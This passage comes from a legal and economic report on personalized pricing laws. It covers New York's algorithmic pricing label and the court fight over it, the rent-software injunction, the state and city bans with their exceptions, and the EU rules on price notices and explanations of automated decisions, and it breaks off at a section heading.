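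He also rejected the argument that the label takes sides in a public debate. The fact that a particular store uses algorithmic pricing is not controversial just because people disagree about whether the practice is good for consumers. New York City had already won a similar case over calorie counts on menus, in which restaurants objected to suggesting that calories matter more than other nutrients.

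The federation's best precedent on the purpose of the law was a 1996 ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Vermont had required labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, which had no discernible effect on the milk. The court ruled that satisfying shoppers' curiosity did not justify the labels. Rakoff distinguished that case because a pricing algorithm affects the price, which is one of the terms of the sale.

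He did not think the label was a heavy burden either, since it is one sentence in any font that customers can easily see. Another appeals court had upheld health warnings that cover half of a cigarette pack. He also pointed out that even if algorithms lower prices on average, as studies show, not every shopper necessarily pays less. Giving promotions to some customers and not others is a form of price discrimination.

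### The appeal

The federation appealed to the Second Circuit in October 2025, and the court does not appear to have ruled. The federation argues that Rakoff should have let it gather evidence, or at least rewrite its complaint, before he ended the case. It compares the label to a law that would make farmers mark their produce "not harvested by American labor", a statement that could be true and still imply that something was wrong with the workers.

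The comparison has some merit, because a government can send a message by choosing which true facts a seller must display. But the calorie ruling gives governments a good deal of room to do this, and the label describes how the store itself sets the customer's price.

In its reply, the state argues that the label "says nothing about how any algorithm calculated the set price" or which data it used, so it cannot mislead anyone about either. The state doubts that a customer buying grilling tools would think the shop had consulted her medical records. Retailers can also add their own explanations. The shoe store could write, "We took $10 off our regular price because these shoes were in your cart", if it really had a regular price.

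Whether the label misleads depends partly on the store. The federation says the label might lead a reasonable person to think the algorithm had worked out the most she would pay. That impression would be unfair to the shoe store, but the thermometer shop's software does something close to this.

The federation also argues that the *Zauderer* test covers only labels that correct deception, and that the state admitted its law had another purpose. The state denies admitting this and argues that the label keeps shoppers from wrongly assuming that everyone is offered the same price, which is also the FTC's theory. In any case, the Second Circuit has applied the lenient *Zauderer* test to labels meant only to inform people, such as Vermont's label for products containing mercury.

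The federation also argues that New York favors some speakers by exempting banks and insurers. It compares the law to a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for drug marketing but allowed sales for other purposes. The Supreme Court struck down that law in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Rakoff answered that *Sorrell* was about a restriction, and that exempting an insurer does not increase a retailer's burden.

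Outside groups have backed both sides. The Washington Legal Foundation's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026) calls the label "large and ominous", although the statute's only size requirement is that customers can easily see it. EPIC (2026) filed a brief supporting the state.

Courts do not apply the lenient test to every disclosure law. New York City tried to make delivery apps share customers' names and contact details with the restaurants that filled their orders. A trial judge applied intermediate scrutiny and struck the law down, as the SDNY Blog describes, and the Second Circuit also found that it violated the First Amendment, according to Law360's *NYC's Food Apps Data Law Goes Too Far, 2nd Circ. Says*. New York's price label is easier to defend because it informs customers about the terms of their own purchase, rather than giving their data to other businesses.

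### RealPage's rent recommendations

A second case concerns RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents for vacant apartments every day. Landlords can ignore the recommendations, but critics say the software's access to confidential data helps them charge as much as possible (Fortune, 2025). The complaint is about coordination between landlords and does not depend on the use of any tenant's personal data.

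In October 2025, New York became the first state to ban the use of pricing algorithms to set residential rents, according to Multifamily Dive (2026). One provision barred landlords from setting rents based on recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function". RealPage sued, arguing that the state was banning advice (Perlman, 2026, *RealPage Defends Case Challenging NY Rental Pricing Law*). The state replied that the algorithms can produce much higher rents than a competitive market would.

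On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni blocked that provision while the case continues. Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test for Personalized Pricing Laws* reports that she held the recommendations are commercial speech even though software generates them. She found that the provision would probably fail intermediate scrutiny but called the decision a "close call". Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that RealPage was only "marginally" likely to win. The state has asked her to reconsider, and RealPage has urged her to stand by the ruling (Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

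Under the reasoning in *Zauderer*, New York's price label faces an easier test than its rent law. The label gives buyers an additional fact and leaves sellers free to say anything else. A ban on using recommendations reduces the information available to the people receiving them, so the state has to show that the ban directly serves a substantial interest and does not reach much further than necessary. Rakoff accepted the FTC staff's initial findings as enough reason for the label and noted that the state did not need empirical data. A court reviewing a ban would examine the evidence of harm more closely.

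### What this means for bans

Devlin thinks the ruling most endangers laws that restrict pricing recommendations, whether those laws regulate the vendors or the businesses that act on them. He names New York's One Fair Price Act, a pending bill against personalized pricing. New York City's council has also approved a ban, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

Charging a price is different from recommending one. In *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017), a case about credit card surcharges, the Supreme Court explained that an ordinary price regulation limits what a store can collect and affects speech only incidentally. A law that bars the thermometer shop from charging a parent $26 because of her diaper orders looks like that kind of regulation, while one that bars a software vendor from recommending $26 looks more like a restriction on speech.

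The distinction may be hard to maintain. New York's rent law also regulated what landlords did, since it applied when they set a rent, but Caproni still treated it as a speech restriction. It was vulnerable probably because the same rent was legal if the landlord chose it alone and illegal if software had suggested it. A ban that depends on the use of a shopper's data, whether a person or software proposes the price, would be less open to this objection. A law against selling data for use in pricing would face a different problem because it would resemble the Vermont law in *Sorrell*.

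Even under intermediate scrutiny, a state can win with good evidence. The Second Circuit upheld New York City's ban on advertising in ride-hailing cars in 2019. In July 2026 it ruled for the city's law on apartment brokers' fees after the city showed that the fees made housing less affordable and that the law helped (Pullano, 2026, *Landlords lose appeal challenging NYC broker fee ban*). A total ban on personalized pricing would be harder to support with evidence, since studies such as Dubé and Misra's find that many customers pay less when prices are personalized.

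### Longer explanations

Courts would probably begin by applying the lenient test to a law requiring a fuller explanation of a price, because the explanation would still concern the seller's own practices. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit indicated that the test could cover a New York law that makes social networks publish their policies on moderating posts. But sellers would have more to challenge in a longer explanation.

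The length of a required disclosure can raise a free speech problem. In *Ibanez v. Florida* (1994), the Supreme Court rejected a disclaimer so detailed that an accountant could not practically list a financial planning credential on a business card. A link beside the price could hold a long explanation, but shoppers may not open it.

Accuracy is a more serious difficulty. Rakoff could call New York's label factual because the same sentence is true of every price that requires it. A reason statement has to differ for each shopper and can be wrong. Suppose a law made the shop tell the parent, "Your diaper orders raised this price by $6." The shop could object that she is paying only $3.53 more than its best single price, and that the state had forced it to endorse a disputed baseline. Legislators could largely avoid this by defining the baseline in the law, perhaps as the price the same software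 would have offered without the shopper's data.

Defining the baseline would not help if the seller's explanation software produced a plausible but false reason. A court would have little reason to apply the lenient test to a requirement that sellers could meet only by publishing statements that are often untrue. A state's ability to require detailed explanations therefore depends partly on how accurately sellers can explain their own models.

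The FTC's proposed standard may be easier to defend than a law that dictates the wording, because it lets sellers choose their own words. Its purpose is also to prevent deception, the purpose the retailers accept as valid under *Zauderer*.

### What shoppers make of the label

The court in the retailers' case had no test results showing how shoppers respond to the label. The federation submitted statements from business owners who feared that customers "may think" the businesses were misusing data. Rakoff gave these statements little weight because the owners could only guess what their customers would think. The federation has since offered to add consumer surveys to a revised complaint, but the state points out that nobody has conducted them.

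The state's claims about shoppers are also largely untested in the case. The state says the label lets people compare prices with others, disable tracking cookies or change their online profiles, citing law journal articles. The fairness research by Priester and colleagues does not test these claims either.

An experiment could measure both understanding and behavior. The thermometer shop could randomly assign parents to see the $26 price alone, the price with New York's label, or the price with a fuller notice that mentions their past orders and that other customers may see a lower price. It could then record who buys and ask each parent whether she thinks she is paying more or less than other people. Parents who saw New York's label could only guess, because the label does not include that information.

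Under the earlier demand formula, 35% of these parents would buy at $26. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%, the test would need about 1,400 parents in each group. The shop could not lawfully leave the label off personalized prices shown to New Yorkers, so it would have to run the test in another state or in a mock store.

Sellers that already display the label may be able to use their sales records to estimate how it affects purchases. A delivery app could compare orders in New York and New Jersey before and after it added the label, using New Jersey to account for changes that affected both states. The companies' answers to the FTC's 2026 orders may include such evidence.

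To comply with section 349-a, a merchant must know which of its prices used data linked to the shopper and be able to show how the label appeared beside each one. If it left the label off a price, it needs records showing that the price used no such data or that an exemption applied. It does not have to explain how the software calculated the price.

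## State and city bans and their exceptions

New York's label rule lets a shop charge a parent $26 because she ordered diapers, as long as it posts one sentence beside the price. Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey went further in 2026 and banned some personalized prices. In October, Seattle became the first US city to enact a ban, and New York City's council passed one on November 12. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counted more than 100 state and federal bills on the subject this year (*Clean-Up on Aisle Three*, 2026).

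These laws still let sellers charge different prices for certain reasons, such as a difference in cost. A seller that relies on one of those reasons needs records to support it.

### What each law covers

The table includes New York State's One Fair Price Act, which the legislature has passed but which was not yet law in mid-November.

| Law | Sellers and products | What it forbids | Enforcement | Start |
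|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Food stores of at least 15,000 square feet and food delivery services; only food exempt from sales tax | Using a shopper's data to set a higher price | Attorney General; up to $10,000 per violation, $25,000 for repeats | October 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retail sellers of goods and restaurant or grocery delivery services | Customized prices based on personal data, except discounts | Attorney General | July 1, 2027 |
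| New Jersey | Anyone selling groceries, including paper, cleaning, health and pet products | Prices that vary between shoppers because of personal data | Attorney General, and customers, who can win triple damages | August 1, 2027 |
| New York City | Any business selling goods or services | Using an algorithm and personal data to offer customers different prices | City consumer agency; up to $1,000 per violation | On the mayor's desk on December 4, 2026 |
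| One Fair Price Act | Most businesses in New York State | The same, plus collecting or selling data for this purpose | Attorney General; up to $5,000, then $20,000 for later violations | 180 days after becoming law |

The thermometer shop could keep its $26 price in Maryland, because the state's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* covers only food. In New Jersey, a thermometer might count as a health product. Connecticut's ban clearly covers thermometers.

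The definitions differ too. Maryland's definition does not require an algorithm, so a manager who looked up a customer's record and raised her price by hand could break the law. New Jersey's includes data inferred from other data, which would cover the shop's $40 estimate of what the parent might pay. Maryland's final version covers a higher price for "a single consumer", and Greenberg Traurig notes that legislators removed the words "group of consumers". So a grocer might argue that a price charged to all diaper buyers is a group price and so isn't covered. The counterargument is that the software still checks each customer's own orders before setting her price.

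The New York City Council passed Introduction 891 by 44–5 (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 891*, 2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports the bill, which becomes law without his signature unless he vetoes it within 30 days. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the One Fair Price Act by November 13 (Smalley, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, 2026), but she was expected to decide by the end of the year. New York governors sometimes sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it in the next session, and supporters worry that Hochul will use this practice to weaken the act.

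California's AB 2564, a bill to ban personalized pricing by retailers, had passed the state Assembly by August. It apparently did not become law, since California is missing from the list of enacted bans in EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, published in November.

Maryland's law is the only one of the three state bans in force, and it may be hard to enforce. The Attorney General's office said it needed another lawyer and a technologist, at about $325,000 a year, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). The department's analysts were unsure that there would be enough complaints to justify the staff. But complaints are a poor guide to how many violations occur, because a shopper who pays extra for milk usually has no way of knowing. A grocer also risks little from a first violation, because the office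 must give it 45 days to fix the problem and cannot sue if it does. The law does not specify whether the fix must include refunds.

### The records behind each exception

Only the seller has the records that explain why the same product was sold at two prices. Greenberg Traurig advises businesses to document the basis for any exception they claim. This is especially important in Connecticut, where a discount must be "verifiably lower" than the regular price and a cost difference must be "justifiable".

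All three state laws allow price differences based on cost. Suppose the parent lives farther away than the other shopper, so delivering her thermometer costs the shop $2 more. Under the shop's formula her price becomes (40 + 14)/2 = $27, and the gap between the two shoppers' prices grows to $7. The shop can prove the $2 difference in cost, but that difference raised her price by only $1. Maryland allows a price "based on" objective costs, and Connecticut allows one "due to" cost differences, which suggests that only the $1 counts. Even if a court accepted the full $2, the shop would still have to explain the other $5.

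New Jersey also bars a grocer that relies on the cost exception from changing the price more than once in 24 hours, so the grocer needs a dated record of its prices as well.

Maryland allows prices to vary with local supply and demand. This clearly lets a supermarket chain charge more at a store with no rivals nearby. The rule is harder to apply to a delivery app, which could charge more for deliveries to wealthy neighborhoods and attribute the difference to local demand. An investigator would need to know whether everyone ordering to the same neighborhood saw the same price, or whether the software combined the address with each customer's past orders. If the neighborhoods differ by race, Maryland's limit on protected-class data could also apply.

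Connecticut also allows "justifiable temporal differences", such as a price that rises with demand. The Chinese courts accepted this explanation for Liu's delivery fee. A seller that relies on this exception should be able to show what another customer would have paid at the same moment.

Connecticut and New Jersey both exempt discounts with public terms that apply equally to everyone who qualifies. The seller needs a dated copy of the posted terms and a log showing that it applied them consistently. A model like ZipRecruiter's, with 133 variables, does not produce terms that a shop could post, but the shop can use a model to choose a simple rule. If the shop learns that visitors from a price-comparison site are reluctant to pay $26, it can publish a $6 coupon on that site. Most parents would still pay $26, though any of them could find and use the coupon.

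Exceptions for loyalty programs vary in strictness. Maryland exempts prices offered through any program that all consumers may join and does not require equal treatment of members, so two members could pay different prices for milk because of their purchase histories. New Jersey requires uniform terms, and a seller that uses personal data for a permitted discount needs the customer's consent to use the data for anything else. According to Greenberg Traurig, the One Fair Price Act might require most businesses to give members strictly uniform benefits, although some discounts could draw on a customer's history with the same seller.

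Maryland's widest exception covers any price, not only a lower one, offered to a consumer who agrees to provide personal data in exchange for it. If accepting an app's general terms counted as agreement, the ban would protect few people who shop by app. FPF points out that the law uses the definition of consent in Maryland's privacy statute, so a grocer would need to show what each customer agreed to and when.

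### What "increased" means on Connecticut's label

Connecticut's ban applies to retailers, while a disclosure rule covers other businesses that sell online to consumers, such as hotels and airlines. From July 2027, these businesses must display the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", or one much like it, when they personalize an online price for any reason other than to give a discount. They must also tell customers about their rights under the state's privacy law.

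New York's label says only that an algorithm used the customer's data. Connecticut's label also says that the price went up, which can be true only relative to another price. In the thermometer example, that other price could be the other shopper's $20, the shop's best single price of $22.47, or whatever price the shop advertises to the public.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-130* (2026) defines the "bona fide market price" as the price a seller regularly advertises to the public "for a reasonably substantial period of time". A discounted price is one verifiably lower than that, and a price equal to it needs no label.

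This baseline is much easier to prove than the $22.47, because the seller needs only dated copies of its advertisements. But the seller chooses its advertised price. A hotel could advertise a room at $260, offer it for $200 to most visitors and charge $260 to someone whose data suggests she is traveling to a funeral. She would see no label because she paid the market price, even though she was denied the lower price because of her data.

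The definition also works poorly for businesses that change prices constantly. An airline might not advertise any fare for a "reasonably substantial period", which the law does not define. Without a market price, the airline cannot show that a personalized fare is a discount. If most travelers see a fare of $300 and the software offers one of them $280, the law, read literally, could require the airline to tell her that her price was increased, which would be false.

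A drafting gap makes this worse. The definition of the market price refers to prices advertised by a "retail seller or third-party delivery service", but the label mainly concerns other businesses, because the ban already stops those two kinds of seller from personalizing prices except for discounts and other permitted reasons. A court could apply the definition to hotels and airlines too. If it did not, a hotel would have no legally recognized baseline. A seller forced to display a false statement would also have a much stronger free speech argument than the retailers who sued over New York's label.

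### The same payments as a surcharge or a discount

The thermometer shop can charge the parent $26 and the shopper from the price-comparison site $20 in two ways. It can advertise the thermometer at $20 and have its software add $6 for parents, or advertise it at $26 and have its software email the other shopper a $6 coupon.

Target's app showed a television at $499 or $599 depending on whether the shopper was inside the store or in its parking lot, according to *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026). The $100 difference could be a surcharge for one group or a discount for the other, depending on which price counts as the regular one.

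The next table shows how each law applies to the two methods, assuming that every law covers thermometers and that the shop does not publish the rule for the coupon.

| Law | $20 price, $6 added for parents | $26 price, $6 coupon for selected shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| Connecticut | Forbidden | Probably allowed if $26 is the regular advertised price |
| New Jersey | Forbidden | Forbidden |
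| New York City | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| One Fair Price Act | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |

Maryland forbids using data to set a "higher price" but does not specify higher than what. The parent could argue that her $26 is higher than the other shopper's $20. The shop would answer that it charged her the regular price and that Maryland exempts promotional offers. The exemption's wording is unclear, and it may cover only offers meant to keep existing customers. Even then, the shop would have a good argument that it had raised nobody's price.

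In Connecticut the coupon is lawful if the shop uses it for a purpose such as attracting a new customer and has regularly advertised the $26 price. It is less clear whether the shop must publish the coupon's terms. FPF reads the law as requiring sellers to post the terms of every exempt discount. Consumer Reports says the law arguably exempts secret discounts. The text supports this second reading, because the duty to post terms appears in the paragraph on public offers, group discounts and loyalty schemes but not in the separate paragraph on attracting and keeping customers.

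New Jersey forbids varying prices based on personal data, whether the price goes up or down, so it treats both methods alike. The coupon would be lawful only if the shop published the conditions and gave it to everyone who met them. The city's exception covers discounts that the council describes as "legitimate and transparent", so it excludes a secret coupon. The One Fair Price Act restricts most data that a seller could use to personalize an offer, probably including the site a shopper came from.

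There are reasons to treat the two methods differently. If the shop advertises $26 and may only lower the price from there, no shopper pays more than the public price, whatever the software infers about her. The $499 cap at ZipRecruiter works the same way. The shopper can also compare the highest price she could face with other shops' prices before handing over any data.

The protection is weak if the shop can advertise any price it likes, but a high list price reduces its profit on anonymous visitors. These visitors have no account and arrive with no useful data, so the shop has to charge them the advertised price. If they are equally likely to be either kind of shopper, the shop's expected profit on each is $3.33 at a list price of $22.47 and $2.95 at $26, about 11% less. A shop that recognizes nearly all its customers would lose little this way. It could advertise $40, send almost everyone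 a coupon and claim that every personalized price was a discount.

The choice between surcharges and discounts also affects people who withhold their data. Anonymous visitors pay $20 if the shop adds surcharges and $26 if it gives discounts, so a law that forbids only surcharges may encourage shops to charge them more.

New Jersey's approach avoids most of these problems, but customers who sue there will still need a baseline price to calculate damages, and FPF notes that it is unclear how a court would measure their loss. If the thermometer counted as a grocery item, the parent would receive $18 after tripling with the other shopper's $20 as the baseline, or $10.59 with the shop's best single price. If the court used the advertised $26, she would have lost nothing.

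### The case for bans

George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Smalley that shoppers have traditionally been anonymous when a seller sets a price. A shop had to guess what its customers would pay, which benefited those who would have paid more. Personal data removes that advantage. A ban can restore it, but a notice doesn't, because the seller still has the same information.

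The argument is strongest where customers have few alternatives. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower who said a ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. This is one person's allegation about an unnamed company, but it resembles the FTC's medical emergency example.

Supporters also expect local bans to have wider effects. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports told Smalley that companies changing their pricing for New York City might make the same change nationwide. That seems more likely for a national retailer with one pricing system than for a delivery app that already applies different rules in each city.

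Bans can reduce what regulators have to prove. New Jersey's Attorney General does not have to weigh injury against benefits, as the FTC does in an unfairness case. The office needs to show only that the price varied because of personal data, and can then leave the grocer to identify an exception. But the state still has to discover the practice first.

### The case against them

The main objection is that bans take away discounts. Uber Eats lets restaurants offer discounts based on customers' search history and previous orders. Josh Gold, an Uber spokesperson, told Kim that the city's ban would put small restaurants with limited marketing budgets at a disadvantage against national chains. The Partnership for New York City, which speaks for large employers, argued in its *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing* that an earlier draft would make companies drop even lawful discounts because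 of the legal risk.

Council Speaker Julie Menin, who sponsored the bill, replied that it would not affect discounts. Andrea Stewart-Cousins, who leads the state Senate, similarly said of the One Fair Price Act that lawmakers were "not trying to capture loyalty programs and legitimate discounts" (WAMC, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*, 2026). These assurances are too broad. A restaurant could probably still advertise 20% off everyone's first order, because anyone can see the rule and qualify once, but it probably could not use software to send the discount only to people who searched for ramen last week. Losing that option would hurt a small restaurant, though less than Gold suggests.

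Some shoppers would pay more under a ban. If the thermometer shop had to charge everyone $22.47, the comparison-site shopper's chance of buying would fall from 29% to 20%, while the parent's would rise from 35% to 44%. The shop would sell as many thermometers as before, but more of them to parents. A ban is easier to defend if the customers who lose their discounts can afford the difference. The thermometer example doesn't show whether they can, though the customers who gained from personalized prices at ZipRecruiter tended to be smaller firms.

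Supporters of the bans can answer that published discounts would still reach many of these customers. A shop can put a coupon on the comparison site or offer money off to students and pensioners. These discounts are less precise than the ones a model sets, so the shop earns less from them and would probably offer fewer.

Companies also object to following different rules in neighboring places. NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, says each jurisdiction's definition forces sellers to build a separate compliance system. The comparison above partly supports this. A delivery company that emails the same unpublished grocery coupon to customers in Connecticut and New Jersey would probably be acting lawfully in Connecticut but not in New Jersey. It could apply the strictest rule everywhere, as Gedye hopes, but its Connecticut customers would then lose coupons that their legislature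 chose to allow.

Private lawsuits divide the two sides more sharply. NetChoice says they would turn every transaction into a litigation risk. Tobin-Miyaji and Anders (2026), who work for EPIC, urged the city council to allow them, arguing that they would deter violations and save the city money. According to its official summary, the final bill provides only for enforcement by the city's consumer agency. New Jersey will offer the first real evidence of the effects of private lawsuits, because its law is the only one of the three state bans that lets customers sue.

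Opponents can also say that legislators are acting on thin evidence. Smalley reports that people suspect grocers, airlines and ride-hailing companies of personalizing prices widely, but that public evidence is limited. Food Trade News' *Connecticut Becomes Second State to Restrict Dynamic Pricing* (2026) predicts little immediate change for supermarkets, because most still use ordinary promotions, digital coupons and loyalty programs that Connecticut's law allows. If so, the bans prevent little harm now, but they also require little of most grocers beyond documenting their discounts. Connecticut and New Jersey have given sellers until the summer of 2027 to do so. The case for acting early is that a rule is easier to impose before companies depend on the practice.

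To defend a price difference under these laws, a merchant must be able to name the exception it relies on and produce records that support it. These may be delivery costs for each order, a history of prices by time and place, or the published terms of a discount with a log of who received it. For a loyalty or consent exception, the merchant needs proof that the customer joined the program or agreed. In Connecticut, a merchant that calls a personalized price a discount also needs dated evidence of the price it regularly advertised.

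## Europe's price notice and right to an explanation

The European Union has required sellers to tell shoppers about personalized prices since May 2022, more than three years before New York's label took effect. EU data protection law also gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. If that right covers prices, a shopper can also demand the reason for her price.

### What the EU notice leaves out

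In 2019, EU legislators added Article 6(1)(ea) to the Consumer Rights Directive. It requires online sellers to tell a consumer before she buys, where applicable, "that the price was personalised on the basis of automated decision-making" (quoted in Rott 2021). The stated purpose in the directive's introduction is to let consumers take the risks of a personalized price into account. Tjon Akon notes in *The Calculus of Data Disclosure and Price Acceptance* that the introduction does not explain how consumers should assess those risks.

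Sellers do not have to disclose the criteria they used, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The thermometer shop could show both shoppers "We personalized this price automatically". As with New York's label, neither shopper would learn which data mattered or which of them was paying more.

*Making Personalised Prices Pro-Competitive and Pro-Consumers* (2020), a university working paper, notes that the directive neither defines a personalized price nor specifies what the notice must contain. It is therefore unclear, as in New York, whether a parent who pays the $26 list price because the software withheld a coupon has received a personalized price. The paper also discusses a right to know the impersonal price, which would be more useful to her than the notice. The shop would then have to decide whether that price is the $22.47 it would charge if everyone paid the same or the price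 an anonymous visitor sees.

The duty also covers only distance sales and sales away from the seller's premises, so a price on a supermarket shelf needs no notice. The directive excludes passenger transport, so airlines do not have to give this notice for their fares. A manager who looks up a customer's record and raises that customer's price by hand does not have to give notice either, because the decision was not automated. Maryland's law would cover that manager.

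Sellers don't have to give notice of ordinary dynamic pricing. But the consumer organization Euroconsumers says in *Dynamic Pricing Definitely Maybe* (2024) that the price could count as personalized if the software also uses consumers' data.

There is little evidence on how many sellers comply. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)258* (2024), part of a report on the 2019 changes, drew on compliance tests that covered personalized pricing, but only on a limited number of websites. Such tests are also limited because a tester who finds no notice cannot tell whether the seller charges everyone the same price or personalizes prices without disclosing it. The 2022 study of Tinder avoided this problem by comparing many users' prices.

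### When a price counts as an automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, could also entitle the parent to an explanation of the $26 price. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. Article 15(1)(h) lets them demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The parent's right to an explanation therefore depends on whether the price qualifies as such a decision.

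The shop's software sets the price without human review, so the decision is automated. The decision may also be automated if a vendor recommends the price and a manager routinely accepts it. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. By the same reasoning, a pricing vendor might owe the parent an explanation even though she has never heard of the vendor.

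It is much harder to show that the price has a significant effect. The parent is free to buy a thermometer elsewhere, and the GDPR's own examples are more serious: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human involvement. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities accepted that a personalized price could have a significant effect if, for example, it was high enough to shut someone out of certain goods or services. A lawyer for the parent could also argue that the price has a legal effect because it becomes a term of her contract.

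An extra $6 for a thermometer almost certainly does not do that. A ride-hailing app that doubles the fare for someone with no other way to reach a hospital would have a much weaker case for saying the same. Many small increases are harder to judge. Under the guidelines, how long an effect lasts also matters, and a shop could use the same estimate to raise the price of everything a household buys for years. The total might be significant even if no single increase was. It is unclear whether a court would assess each price separately or the estimate behind all of them.

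If the price crossed the threshold, Article 22 would permit it only if it were necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. The shop can sell thermometers at one price, so personalization is hardly necessary, and it would probably need the parent's explicit consent. Besides explaining the price, the shop would have to let her request human review, give her view and contest the result. Sellers therefore have a strong incentive to argue that their prices don't cross the threshold. Rott wrote in 2021 that Article 22 had had no effect on personalized prices, partly because of legal uncertainty. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on a retail price since then.

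Even if the price falls below the threshold, the parent can ask for a copy of her personal data. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that this right of access covers a credit profile a company generates about someone. The shop's estimate that she would pay up to $40 is a similar profile, so she could probably obtain it, along with her order history. She would then know the estimate, but not that it was based on her diaper orders.

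The answer to her request might come too late to help her return the thermometer. EU law usually lets online shoppers cancel a purchase within 14 days of delivery, but a company normally has a month to answer a request for data.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the case of a customer it calls CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as too great a risk.

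CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had given her a score and said that it had "given equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not let her understand how the company had calculated the score.

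Dun & Bradstreet gave her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who concluded that the company must disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
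- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation. The Vienna court had reason to want a check because Dun & Bradstreet had shown CK a score indicating very good credit, while according to the assessment that the phone operator received, CK could not pay €10 a month.

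The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much CK was entitled to know. On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the company had to explain to her, in a concise and intelligible form, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The judges added that a company must explain its system even if it is complicated.

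The judges also suggested that the company could explain the result by telling CK how much a change in her data would have altered it. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "With two more years at your current address, you would have passed". The judges left the Vienna court to decide whether this would be enough for CK, so companies cannot assume that one such statement always complies.

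The words "actually applied" require the explanation to describe what really produced the result, which matters as much as keeping it simple. If the phone operator's assessment differed from the score that CK saw, the company had to explain the difference.

The ruling made the law much clearer, but more than five years after an Austrian court had found the explanation inadequate, CK's case still had to return to Vienna for a decision. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a $6 price difference.

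### Explaining the $26 price

The table shows how four possible explanations would probably fare if the thermometer price did meet the threshold, perhaps because a court treated the shop's estimate as affecting everything the parent buys there.

| What the shop tells the parent | Likely result under the ruling |
|---|---|
| The price formula and the full model for estimating V, the most she would pay | Fails, because she could not work out how her data affected the price |
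| A record of every calculation that led to $26 | Fails, because it would be accurate but far too long |
| "We gave your orders and your browsing equal weight." | Fails, because it does not show how the price came about, and here it is false |
| "We estimated what you would pay from your past orders, including newborn diapers. Without the diaper orders, the price would have been $20." | Probably passes |

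The last explanation is more informative than New York's label or the FTC's sample notice because it identifies the data and how much they changed her price. It also avoids most of the argument over the baseline price, since the shop only has to claim that its software would have offered $20 without the diaper orders, not that $20 is the normal price. The shop can check this by rerunning the software without those orders.

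A true "what if" statement can still mislead. Suppose, as before, that the software also uses a data broker's estimate of the parent's income, which accounts for $1 of the $6 gap. The shop could tell her, "With a lower income estimate, the price would have been $25", but this leaves out the diaper orders, which added $5. The Court of Justice partly prevents this by requiring that people be able to understand which of their data the company used, so the shop would have to mention both inputs. A careful court would also expect both amounts.

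Someone who had bought the diapers as a gift could contest the price on that basis. For a parent, the explanation might only confirm that the estimate was right. She could still object to the shop's use of her orders, but the ruling entitles her to an explanation, not a price of $20.

### What a seller can keep secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that wants to keep something confidential must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person can see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, which the expert's list of scores would have contained.

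The thermometer shop plausibly has a secret to protect. It sets its price at p = (V + c)/2, where c is its unit cost, so c = 2p − V. A rival who knew the formula, the $26 price and the $40 estimate of V for the parent could work out that the shop pays (2 × 26) − 40 = $12 for each thermometer. The estimate of V is the parent's personal data, but the formula and unit cost are the shop's business information.

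An authority could settle this by reading the formula and giving the parent her estimate and the "what if" statement. It could also check the statement against other shoppers' prices without showing the parent their records. She would have to trust the authority's check, but that is better than trusting the shop alone. According to Rott, the leading legal opinion before the ruling read the right of access narrowly to protect sellers' algorithms.

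If thousands of customers pooled their "what if" statements, a competitor could estimate how strongly the software responds to each input, even though some statements would reveal little by themselves. A shop might cite this risk to argue for rounding the amounts or giving only the direction of the effect. But if the shop said only that the diaper orders "raised the price", the parent probably couldn't judge whether the effect was worth contesting.

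### The Digital Fairness Act

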